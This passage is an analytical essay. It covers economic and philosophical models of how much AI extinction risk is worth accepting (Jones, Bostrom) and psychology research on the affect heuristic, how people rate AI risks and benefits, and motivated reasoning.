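If a year of life is worth six times annual consumption, running the AI for another year at an annual risk of 1% is as bad as losing 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so the planner should go ahead. But as people grow richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra money. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the loss is then 1% × 10 = 10%, the same as the gain.

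How soon that happens depends on the last input. Suppose first that every doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount, which economists call logarithmic utility. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, a year of life is then worth 6 + ln(c) times annual consumption. This reaches 10 when ln(c) is 4, when people are about 55 times richer. At 10% growth that takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.01 × 40), or about 67%, so the planner would be accepting about a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

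The answer is very different if the value of extra money falls faster as people get richer. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 times annual consumption, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. That value reaches 10 times annual consumption when people are only 57% richer, so the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of 4%. Even infinite wealth would not change this much, because this assumption limits how much better off money can make anyone.

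Even with logarithmic utility, if the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss in the first year is 2% × 6 = 12%. This is more than the 10% gain, so the planner should never start.

Now suppose someone convinces the planner that AI would bring growth of 20%. At the same 2% annual risk and with logarithmic utility, the planner should run the AI for 20 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. The planner accepts more total risk because the benefit is larger, even though each year is exactly as dangerous as before. Anyone who inferred from this decision that the AI must be fairly safe would be making the same mistake as the doctor with the cancer drug.

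The prospect of faster growth might be evidence of a higher risk. Jones thinks an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten human survival. His simple model doesn't include this connection, so someone who doubles the growth rate should ask whether to raise the risk as well. At 20% growth and a 4% annual risk, the planner would again choose not to start.

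The results are fragile in other ways. In the model, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and the planner can't wait for a safer AI. Houlden (2024) extended the model in a forum post, but the results first published contained a programming error. The correction in August 2025 showed that a pause was the best choice for some settings.

Jones found that the faster extra money loses its value as people get richer, the less risk from AI is worth taking, with one important exception. If AI also leads to medicines that make people live longer, its benefits and dangers can both be measured in years of life, and large risks can become worth taking even for someone who cares little about being richer.

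### Risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to heart surgery and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without an operation he will soon die anyway.

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Let x be the chance that it goes badly. Launching it now gives people more expected years than never launching it if

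(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

That figure is so high mainly because of the assumed 1,400 years. If successful superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The calculation also treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, so he also tries versions in which later years count for less.

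"Now or never" is an artificial choice, since people could use a delay to make the AI safer. Bostrom's next model therefore asks how long to wait. Rearranging his formula shows that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate that Bostrom assumes before a launch (1/40, to match 40 remaining years of life), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is how fast safety research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%. The best wait is then a little over nine years if the risk begins at 50% and about eight months if it begins at 20%. If it begins at 10%, there is no reason to wait.

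People also die during a delay, and the model assumes that 2.5% do each year. When the risk is 50%, a year of research lowers it by about five percentage points, which is worth the wait. When the risk is 10%, a year lowers it by only one point, which is less than the 2.5% who die in that time. The assumed death rate is about three times the actual one, so the model may overstate the harm of a short wait.

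This model, like Jones's, treats the risk and the benefit separately. Suppose the risk again begins at 50% and falls by 10% a year, but success would give people a life expectancy of only 60 years. It is then best to launch when the risk has fallen to 6.4%, after more than 19 years. The smaller benefit makes it worth waiting twice as long, but an AI launched in any given year is just as likely to kill everyone. Once the benefit is large, increasing it further makes little difference. Raising the life expectancy from 1,400 years to 14,000 would raise the risk at which it is best to launch only from 18.6% to 19.1%.

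In a later version, Bostrom lets the decision-maker learn about the risk. She starts out thinking the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. She then runs safety tests, and a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test. Without any safety work between tests, one pass would lower her estimate from 50% to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. The prospect of living 1,400 years affects what she does with the results, but not her estimate of the risk.

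Bostrom also expects research to reduce the risk fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He warns that his models leave out the ways a badly run pause could backfire, and that they do not by themselves support any particular policy.

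### Whose lives are in the sum

Bostrom's limit of 97% is about average life expectancy, and an average can hide how unequally the years are shared. He notes that x could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would call that acceptable. A defender can fairly reply that the simple model is only meant to show when life expectancy rises, not how much risk people should accept. But then nobody should quote 97% as an acceptable level of risk.

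Even people who agree about the danger have different interests. Suppose the risk again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. By Bostrom's formula, an old man who expects to live five more years should want to launch at once, because he would accept any risk below about 65%. A young woman who expects to live 60 more years should want to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk is down to 13%. Jones finds a similar division by income, since poor people gain more from extra money and might reasonably take more risk to get it.

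Bostrom thinks there is reason to move faster, at least for anyone who gives extra weight to people who are badly off, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Some of them would disagree. A grandmother, for example, may prefer a delay for her grandchildren's sake, although Bostrom answers that her grandchildren may want to move faster for her sake.

Bostrom's calculation leaves out people who don't exist yet. In a preface to the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he had planned to include a second analysis focused on reducing the risk of extinction, but cut it for length. In the discussion there, he said he would not argue that the paper's viewpoint was the correct one or the one he would endorse all things considered.

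Including future people could reverse the answer. Suppose 800 billion people will be born if humanity survives. When the risk has fallen to 18.6%, one more year of research would cut it by about 1.9 percentage points, saving about 15 billion expected future lives. At the present death rate, about 60 million of the eight billion people alive now would die during that year. Anyone who gives future lives even a tenth of the weight of present ones should keep waiting.

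One defence of leaving future people out is that governments rarely give much weight to those who might live thousands of years from now, though a critic may think governments are wrong to do this. A better defence is that if humanity dies out, the people who would have been born will never exist to be harmed, and some philosophers conclude that their absence is no loss to anyone. Others find it hard to believe that the end of humanity would be no worse than eight billion separate deaths.

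Jones counts future generations, but in his simple model they don't change the answer. They would lose their lives in a catastrophe, but they would also enjoy the extra wealth forever, so adding more of them increases the losses and the gains in the same proportion. This holds because his planner must decide once and for all how much AI to use. If humanity can delay AI and still have it later, future people lose almost nothing by the delay. Whether counting them favours caution therefore depends on whether a pause would end, and Bostrom worries that it might not.

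Neither model accounts for consent, either. The heart patient chooses his operation, but nobody has asked most of the people whom superintelligence might kill. Bostrom's comparison can justify accepting a large risk to oneself, but it is much less clear that it can justify imposing the same risk on strangers, some of whom would refuse. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and hopes to reach 65, called Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*).

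Supporters of a quick launch can reply that delay also harms people without their consent. According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day, and nobody has asked them whether they want to wait for safer AI. Waiting is therefore not neutral, and no policy could get everyone's agreement. That does not make every policy acceptable. A society can take a vote, compensate those who lose, or demand a lower risk than the average person would accept for himself, as Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary activities suggests it might.

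Jones's planner avoids these difficulties because he decides for everyone and cares about everyone equally. The post *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". A few companies and governments may make the choice instead. Binder (2021) calculated in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger ones. If an elderly founder would launch at 65% and most of the public would not, even an accurate estimate of the danger will not protect the public unless they have a say in the decision.

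## Why people judge beneficial technologies to be less risky

Jones and Bostrom let the benefits of AI change how much danger a planner should accept, but not how much danger there is. Most people do not keep their judgments of benefit and risk so separate. In Frank's study, people who thought Covid-19 vaccines did more good also tended to think they were less risky, and researchers have found the same pattern in opinions about many other technologies.

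Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that the pattern was connected with how people felt about an activity in general (*A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit*, 1994). People who liked it tended to rate its risks as low and its benefits as high, and people who disliked it did the reverse.

Finucane and colleagues developed this into a theory called the affect heuristic. "Affect" is psychologists' word for a feeling that something is good or bad, and a heuristic is a mental short cut. Suppose an interviewer asks a woman how risky nuclear power is. She pictures, perhaps, Chernobyl or a town with its lights on, and each image comes with a good or bad feeling. To answer carefully, she would have to recall accidents and compare them with those of other industries. It is easier to consult her overall feeling, and if that is bad, she says that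 nuclear power is very risky. Asked about its benefits, she consults the same feeling and says that they are small, so her two answers are related even if nothing she knows connects the risks with the benefits.

According to the theory, the feeling comes first, but Alhakami and Slovic's finding does not establish this. Someone could study nuclear power carefully, find large benefits and small risks, and like it for that reason. Finucane and colleagues therefore ran two experiments.

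### Rating against the clock

If people rely on their feelings because it is quicker, they should rely on them more when they are in a hurry. In the first experiment, 54 psychology students in Australia rated 23 things, such as cars, pesticides and alcoholic drinks, for their risk and their benefit to Australian society. For 28 of the students, a clock on the screen ran out after 5.2 seconds, and the computer then beeped until they answered. The other 26 could take as long as they liked.

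For each item, the researchers checked whether students who saw more benefit also saw less risk. The correlation between perceived benefit and perceived risk averaged −0.37 among students under time pressure and −0.12 among the others. The difference was largest for alcoholic drinks, where the correlation was 0.07 without time pressure and −0.71 with it.

The result fits the theory but is not very strong. A correlation based on fewer than 30 people can easily be wrong by 0.2, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant for only five of the 23 items. The researchers also compared each student's ratings of different items. The average correlations were −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a borderline difference. The time pressure was also fairly mild, since the hurried students spent about 101 seconds on their risk ratings, compared with 127 seconds for the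 others.

Putting the students under time pressure also cannot show what they based their answers on. A hurried student might consult his feelings about alcohol, or just remember concluding long ago that it does more harm than good. Either would give him a quick answer to both questions.

### Reading about only one side

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to change people's opinions. Students at the University of Oregon (the paper gives both 213 and 219 as their number) rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a paragraph about each technology and rated it again. One group read only that the risks were high, another that the risks were low, a third that the benefits were high, and a fourth that the benefits were low.

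The low-risk paragraph on nuclear power, for example, described a good safety record and federal regulators at every plant. Students who read it lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their rating of the benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph had not praised any benefit.

Many individual responses did not follow the average pattern. The researchers made 657 attempts to change a student's mind, counting each student's response to each paragraph separately. In half of them, the student's rating of what the paragraph described moved as intended. In a third it stayed the same, and in the rest it moved the wrong way. In the 331 successful attempts, the other rating moved as the theory predicts only 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time, and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time. Both ratings therefore moved as predicted in about 149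 of the 657 attempts, or 23%.

The tendency may be real even though the prediction often failed. Among the successful attempts, the other rating moved as predicted about twice as often as it moved the opposite way. That comparison may overstate the support for the theory because it leaves out students whom the paragraph did not persuade. Across all 657 attempts, the other rating moved as predicted 34% of the time and the opposite way 22% of the time, a smaller difference that still favours the theory.

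### What happened when others repeated it

Efendic and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 American and British adults and the same paragraphs. The average changes in the rating that a paragraph did not discuss were as follows:

| What participants read | What they were not told about | Change in that rating |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |
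| Risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |

Three of the four results match the prediction. In the fourth, playing down the benefits convinced people that the benefits were smaller but did not make them see more risk. There was a hint of this in the original experiment, where low-benefit paragraphs did not raise the average risk rating of nuclear power or food preservatives.

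This exception is hard to interpret because no group rated the technologies twice without reading a persuasive paragraph in between. People may become a little less worried whenever they rate a risk for the second time. If they would have lowered their ratings by 0.38 points anyway, the high-benefit paragraphs lowered them by another 0.24 and the low-benefit ones raised them by 0.24. The safest comparison is between the two groups that read about benefits, whose changes in risk ratings differed by 0.48 points. What people read about benefits therefore did affect how risky they said the technologies were.

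The effect in the other direction was more than three times as large. The two groups that read about risk differed by 1.75 points in how their benefit ratings changed. The experiment therefore found only a modest tendency to infer that a technology is safe because it is promising, and a stronger tendency to think a technology less useful after hearing that it is dangerous.

### Whether feeling is the cause

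Both experiments show that information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology can change ratings of the other. They don't show that feelings cause the change, because neither measured how participants felt about nuclear power before and after they read about it. Efendic and colleagues did ask the American participants about their general mood, and found that the link between risk and benefit ratings was somewhat stronger in people in a more pleasant mood. But general mood is different from how a person feels about a particular technology, such as food preservatives.

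One rival explanation is that people interpret the questions differently from how the researchers intended. Oregon students had to say how beneficial each technology was "to US society as a whole". A student who has just read about radioactive waste might reasonably subtract that harm from nuclear power's benefits and answer that it is less beneficial as a whole. Likewise, Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may understand "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good".

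Only a little subtraction is needed to produce correlations like those in the first experiment. Suppose that people's private opinions about a technology's benefit and harm vary equally and are unrelated. When someone asks about the benefit, each person subtracts a fraction k of the harm, and when someone asks about the risk, each subtracts the same fraction of the benefit. The correlation between the answers is then

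−2k / (1 + k²)

If people subtract half, the correlation is −0.8. If they subtract a fifth, it is about −0.38, almost the same as the average in the hurried group. Finucane and colleagues thought time pressure would discourage this sort of calculation, but people may not need to calculate, because whether a technology is good or bad on the whole is often an easy question.

If people subtract a technology's benefits when they rate its risk, they may have sensible beliefs about the danger and merely express them badly. They would be rating how acceptable the technology is on a scale meant for how risky it is. Anyone who took their ratings literally would still underestimate the danger of popular technologies. The word "safe" causes similar confusion. Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by asking how many people a year a technology will kill. If praising its benefits also lowered people's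 estimates of deaths, subtraction would be a much less likely explanation.

People may also have had reasons to change their estimates of risk. According to the high-benefit paragraph, nuclear power already produced a substantial proportion of America's electricity. A reader could infer that many reactors had been running for years, and that he would have heard of more disasters if they were very dangerous. According to the low-benefit paragraph, nuclear power produced only a small percentage of the country's electricity. That suggests fewer reactors, and so less danger to the whole country. This might explain why the paragraph did not make people more worried. Efendic and colleagues offer another possible reason, that people know useless things are seldom very dangerous.

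Such inferences are not always good, and nobody knows how many participants made them. But because some may have, a change in someone's risk rating after reading about benefits does not by itself prove irrationality. One would have to ask what the person had learned about the danger. Someone relying on the affect heuristic should find that hard to answer, although they might invent a reason afterwards.

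A better test would change people's feelings without telling them anything about the technology. Efendic and colleagues cite an experiment that came close, in which participants rated risk higher after looking at photographs of houses in flooded regions. But the photographs may have worked partly by making floods easier to imagine. More recent research has found that bringing examples to mind can affect judgements of risk more than feelings do.

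### When different people rate the risks and the benefits

People may also adjust their second answer to fit their first. Someone who has just called skydiving very risky might feel silly calling it very beneficial. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, tested this with 575 Swedes aged 19 to 35 and a list of 64 activities. They asked 195 people only about risk, 193 only about benefit, and 187 about both.

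The researchers averaged the risk and benefit ratings for each activity. The correlation between these averages was −0.85 when the same people rated both and −0.86 when different people did. People in the separate groups rated only risk or only benefit, so they could not have adjusted one rating to fit the other. Such adjustment therefore cannot be the main cause of the correlation between the averages.

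However, a correlation this strong may have little to do with the affect heuristic. The list included ecstasy, smoking and shoplifting as well as drinking water, eating salad and reading. When a later group of 41 students filled in nearly the same questionnaire, ecstasy scored 6.28 out of 7 for risk and 1.65 for benefit, while reading scored 1.42 and 6.10. The students may have felt strongly about both, but they were also right that ecstasy is riskier and less beneficial than reading. A list with enough risky items of little benefit and enough safe, beneficial ones would produce an inverse correlation even if everybody judged every item accurately.

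Among recreational activities, such as playing chess and watching television, the correlation between perceived risk and benefit was only −0.35. Group averages also don't show how much people vary. When the researchers calculated a separate correlation for each person who had rated both risk and benefit, the average was −0.50. They warned against drawing strong conclusions about individual minds from the group averages.

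When different people judge the same technology, its real risk is the same for all of them, so differences in real risk can't explain an inverse correlation between their judgments of risk and benefit, as they could across a list of technologies. The correlation could still arise because people subtract one from the other when judging, or because they have heard different facts.

### Whether more thought weakens the link

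If the affect heuristic is a shortcut, people who think more carefully should rely on it less. Skagerlund and colleagues gave their 41 students a test of whether they check the first answer that occurs to them. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and students have to work out the price of the ball. Most people first think of ten cents, but the answer is five. Students who did better on the test tended to show a weaker inverse relationship between risk and benefit in their own ratings. The correlation was 0.44, falling to 0.32 after the researchers allowed for general intelligence. Because the sample was so small, this result is only suggestive.

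A much larger study found the opposite. Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, asked 3,228 Swedes how much harm and benefit five technologies bring to humans: pesticides, food additives, vaccinations, gene technology for plants and gene technology for stem cells. Participants also completed a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. People high in this trait tend to do better on questions like the one about the bat and ball, so the researchers expected them to show less of the inverse relationship.

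Among the 635 people who enjoyed thinking most, the correlations between perceived harm and perceived benefit ranged from −0.39 for pesticides to −0.60 for vaccinations. Among the 500 who enjoyed it least, all five correlations were positive, ranging from 0.34 to 0.44.

The positive correlations may partly reflect boredom. Each participant answered 16 questions about each technology, and the people who disliked thinking gave harms and benefits alike average ratings of about 7 out of 11. If one bored person rates everything 9 and another rates everything 5, their answers will produce a positive correlation even if neither has an opinion about the technology.

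The inverse relationship was so strong among people who like to think that boredom can't explain it. Alhakami and Slovic had found that ratings of risk and benefit were furthest apart in people who liked or disliked an activity, and closer together in people who felt neutral. Yet Sleboda and Lagerkvist found a wide gap even among neutral people if they enjoyed thinking. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which a strong feeling replaces thought. Perhaps people who think about a technology form one overall judgment of it and use that to rate both its risks and its benefits, or perhaps they use their reasoning to defend an opinion they already hold.

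### How people rate AI

AI is a good test of the pattern because many people expect it to be both very useful and very dangerous. Surveys so far have given mixed results.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found an inverse correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit among both AI experts and the public. It suggests that people may align the two opinions because conflicting ones are uncomfortable to hold. In both groups, perceived benefits influenced people's overall opinion of AI more than perceived risks did, and the influence of risk was weaker among experts. The experts may have been less worried because they understood AI better, or they may have recognised the dangers as well as anyone but given them less weight.

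As with the Swedish list, some AI applications may really be high in risk and low in benefit. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) describes a representative German survey of 71 tasks that AI might perform, in which people gave deciding legal cases that combination of ratings. Someone could do so without relying on any feeling about AI if they think that judges already decide cases adequately and that a mistake could send an innocent person to prison.

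In other surveys, people see large benefits and large risks at once. *LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2025 survey of a representative sample of 1,388 Dutch adults about using AI chatbots for health questions. On five-point scales, they rated the benefits 3.65 and the risks 3.54 on average.

High averages do not rule out the inverse pattern. If three people rate benefit and risk at 5 and 3, 4 and 4, and 3 and 5, both averages are 4 and the correlation is −1. Beets and colleagues do not report the correlation between the two ratings, but other figures in their paper allow a rough estimate. They measured how strongly each rating predicted people's intention to use a chatbot, with all the answers put on a common scale. The coefficient for risk was −0.14 when they considered risk alone and −0.16 when they included benefits, whose coefficient was 0.51.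 In a simple regression, where r is the correlation between risk and benefit ratings,

−0.14 = −0.16 + 0.51 × r

which gives an r of about 0.04. Had the true correlation been −0.5, the coefficient for risk alone would have been about −0.42. The estimate is rough, because each participant rated two situations and the researchers used a more complicated model to allow for this. But it suggests that these people's opinions of the risks and benefits were nearly unrelated.

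The wording of the questions may explain why the results differ from those of earlier studies. Beets and colleagues asked whether people agreed with specific statements, rather than how "risky" or "beneficial" chatbots were. For example, one statement was that a chatbot can answer an unlimited number of questions, and another was that it could leak private information. A person can easily agree with both without judging chatbots in general. The difference in results is what we would expect if vague words cause much of the inverse pattern. However, some people agree with almost any statement, which would push the correlation upwards and could hide a weak inverse relationship.

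*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, also measures AI's perceived benefits and risks with separate sets of statements, because people may rate both high or both low. One benefit statement is that AI could help humanity deal with existential threats, and one risk statement is that unchecked AI could itself become such a threat. Both could be true, so a person can consistently agree with both.

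*Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study of trust in AI in China, reports a similar disagreement in earlier research. Some studies find that people who see more benefit in AI see less risk, while a growing number find that people rate it high on both. A study of medical AI, *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions*, even found that people who perceived more risk tended to view the technology more favourably. It suggests that people who recognise the dangers may also recognise how much medical AI could improve care, but it advises caution because the attitudes it measured were closely related.

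Polls that ask for a single verdict on a technology cannot show whether people who see more benefit in it also see less risk. Gallup (2026) found that 52% of American adults thought AI did equal amounts of harm and good, while 9% thought it did more good than harm. The 52% could include both people who expect AI to cure cancer and put millions out of work, and people who expect it to have little effect.

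## Motivated reasoning and dislike of the remedy

Some people have no feelings about a technology but badly want one answer about it. A man who has drunk water from lined pipes for a year would like to hear that the lining is harmless, even if he has never thought about pipes. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews experiments on how such wishes affect what people conclude.

Motivated reasoning occurs when the conclusion someone wants affects how they look for evidence or weigh it. Kunda distinguished it from reasoning by people who just want the right answer. In her account, people try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade an impartial observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. They don't notice that they would have built a different case if they had wanted a different answer.

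A councillor who wants to keep the lining might recall two nearby towns that have used it without trouble, but not a third that dug it out. Kunda describes an experiment of her own in which some people came to think that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. The first group was quicker to recall times when they had behaved like introverts, and slower to recall times when they had behaved like extraverts.

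When the councillor then reads the evidence, he is more critical of the unwelcome part. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies that used different methods, one finding that executions deter crime and the other that they don't. Both sides were harder on the methods of the study that contradicted them. Their complaints, such as small samples or missing controls, were good ones, but they applied them mainly to the study they disliked.

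A wish can also affect which rule of reasoning a person uses, sometimes for the better. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green, and people usually ignore what share of the city's cabs are green. People told to answer as though they were the green cab company's lawyer did take this share into account, and gave lower estimates of the chance that the cab was green if green cabs were rare. Kunda noted that they may have searched for a rule that suited them, or may just have searched harder.

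Finally, the councillor needs a justification he can defend, which limits how far his dislike of the remedy can sway him. In several experiments, people who expected to meet or date a stranger rated that stranger as more likeable. But when men knew only a woman's tastes in things such as food and colours, expecting to date her made no difference, perhaps because they had no basis for a favourable opinion. By the same reasoning, the councillor can't easily dismiss ten clear positive tests. He can much more easily dismiss one positive test if there is also a negative one and a technical dispute about the sample, and evidence about a new technology is often mixed in this way.

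This explains how an appeal to consequences can influence people who, like the participants in van Eemeren and Garssen's experiment, would think it unreasonable if someone stated it openly. A councillor would be embarrassed to say that the lining is harmless because removing it would be expensive. He doesn't have to say it, because the expense affects which premises he looks for without being one of them.

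### Liking, wishing and lying

Motivated reasoning differs from the affect heuristic in that it starts from a conclusion someone wants rather than from a feeling about the technology. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. For example, a man may hate the chemical plant where he works and still want to believe it is safe, because he has to go in every morning.

The affect heuristic is also a mental shortcut, whereas motivated reasoning can involve weeks of research. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people judge risks, said in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that needs and goals can influence systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that even expert scientists are sometimes prone to this. This may partly explain why people who enjoyed thinking showed the strongest inverse relationship between perceived harm and benefit in the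 Swedish survey.

Plain wishful thinking needs no argument, and someone doing it may just say "it'll be fine." A motivated reasoner can explain why it will be fine, and may find another explanation if you refute the first.

Clifford's shipowner was not lying, because he had become sincerely convinced that his ship was safe. A dishonest owner who knew or thought the ship was unsafe would have kept his own children off it, while a self-deceived one might have let them sail. In this respect the self-deceived owner is more dangerous, since he no longer has an accurate estimate of the risk to act on, even in private.

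### When the remedy is unwelcome

People may want to deny a problem because it frightens them or because they dislike the suggested remedies. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that the second motive explains much of the disagreement over climate science in the United States. Republicans doubt the science more than Democrats do, perhaps because they object to the regulations usually discussed alongside it. Their doubt need not mean that they fear warming more or less than Democrats do.

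In the main experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures will rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then considered a proposed policy. Some read about a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, and others about a policy that relied on the free market, for instance through innovative green technology. According to Duke University's press release about the research, *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, 55% of the Republicans who read about the free-market policy thought temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 22% of those who read about regulation. Among Democrats, the choice of policy made no difference.

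The researchers found something similar with air pollution. Among Republicans, those with unusually strong free-market views were more willing to accept the American Lung Association's warnings when the proposed policy suited those views.

They also tested people on the other side of politics. Participants read about violent home break-ins, together with a proposal either to loosen gun laws or to tighten them. People who favoured gun control tended to say that such break-ins were less frequent when the proposal was to loosen the laws. The number of past break-ins does not depend on what Congress does next, so if the Republicans made a mistake, these participants made the same one.

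The three experiments were small, with between 120 and 188 participants each. If 60 Republicans took part in the climate experiment, 30 with each policy, the gap of 33 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 23 points, so the true gap could be from 10 to 56 points. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) gives different figures for agreement with the United Nations' climate panel, 64% and 17%, which would make the gap 47 points.

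A gap of 33 points amounts to changing one mind in three by rewriting a paragraph about policy. Messages about climate change rarely have so large an effect. Climate Advocacy Lab, which advises campaigners, summarises two reviews of such messages and reports that the average one changed about one mind in 43. A larger study would probably find a smaller gap, because small experiments with striking results often overstate them. Campbell and Kay's participants may also have been unusually responsive, or their questions unusually good at detecting the effect. According to the Duke press release, larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture.

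### Values and nanotechnology

If people doubt a danger because they dislike the remedy, their political values should affect how they interpret what they read about a technology they have never heard of. Nanotechnology, the making of things on the scale of atoms and molecules, was a good test case in 2006, when polls found that up to 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. The few who had heard more were mostly in favour, and some commentators concluded that everyone else would also come to favour it once they learned more.

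Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested this with 1,862 Americans. About 1,500 of them read only a short neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as faster computers and better treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as particles that might be harmful to inhale and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, and by how much.

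The researchers had also measured whether people put the individual or the community first, and whether they preferred hierarchy or equality. They expected individualists to dismiss technological dangers, because admitting them would justify restraining markets, and people who favour hierarchy to do the same out of loyalty to those in charge. They expected egalitarians and communitarians to take such dangers seriously, since they already distrust industry. The theory that people fit their beliefs about risk to their values is known as cultural cognition. Its account of individualists is close to solution aversion, because in both, people deny a danger to avoid a restriction.

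The balanced paragraphs divided people along the lines the theory predicted, without making them more favourable overall. The researchers also concluded that knowing about nanotechnology did not cause people to like it. People who liked technology in general were more likely both to read about nanotechnology and to approve of it. The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), likewise found no support for the idea that familiarity with nanotechnology leads people to approve of it.

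This result is less damning than it sounds, because they asked whether the risks of nanotechnology outweigh its benefits. An answer to that is close to an acceptability claim, not a risk claim, so values belong in it. Two readers could agree about how probable invisible monitoring devices are and how many diseases nanotechnology will cure, and still give opposite answers because one cares more about privacy. Before reading the paragraphs, they would have had little to disagree about. Testing whether values had affected beliefs about the facts would require a question such as how many people will fall ill from breathing in the particles.

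### Whether a motive is needed

Even a clear difference in people's factual beliefs would not prove that any of them had engaged in motivated reasoning. People who want different conclusions usually also start with different beliefs, which affect what they can reasonably conclude. Kunda called this the most damaging criticism that research on motivated reasoning had faced, and reported that some theorists thought the dispute could not be settled. Nobody would call a physicist biased for suspecting that a perpetual-motion machine has a hidden battery. Someone with good reasons to think that executions deter crime may likewise be right to distrust a study that finds they don't.

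Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argued that many later experiments have the same weakness, even though they assign people to groups at random. In one common design, everyone reads about a study with identical methods, but half are told it reached a conclusion they like and half are told it reached one they dislike. In another, people read the same information with an endorsement from either their own party or the other one. Both designs change whether people want to believe what they read, but they also change how plausible it is given what people already thought, or how much they trust whoever is behind it. Either of these changes could produce the result.

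The climate experiment is open to a version of this objection. Imagine a reader who puts the odds of so large a temperature rise at 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. He thinks that people who want a carbon tax would predict the rise whether or not it was coming, so a prediction from them has a likelihood ratio of one and leaves him at 33%. He thinks that people who praise free markets would predict it 80% of the time if it was coming and 20% of the time if it wasn't. A prediction from them has a ratio of four:

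(1 : 2) × 4 = 4 : 2

That is a probability of 67%. He therefore believes the statement when it seems to come from a market-minded writer and doubts it otherwise. He may be wrong about people who want carbon taxes, but he is not basing his belief on what he wants.

The researchers could separate the two explanations by showing participants that a coin toss had decided which policy appeared below the statement. Participants could then infer nothing from the policy about who wrote the statement or how far to trust the writer. If Republicans still doubted the warming more when the policy was regulation, dislike of the remedy would be the more likely cause.

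A more general solution is to give people a stake at random and keep everything else the same. Kunda and a colleague did this in 1989 with a history quiz. Every participant watched the same man answer every question correctly. Some expected to have him as a partner and others as an opponent. Those who expected to play against him thought he was worse at history than his expected partners did. They also thought luck mattered more in the game and the average student was better at it. Even they rated him above average, since his perfect score was hard to ignore. Because the roles were assigned at random, the two groups had no reason to start with different beliefs about his ability.

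Kunda could not assign people a stake in the conclusion, so she used a comparison group. She gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men presumably had the same beliefs about caffeine but nothing to fear from the article, and how much they consumed made no such difference. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the danger as serious.

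### Shocks and losses

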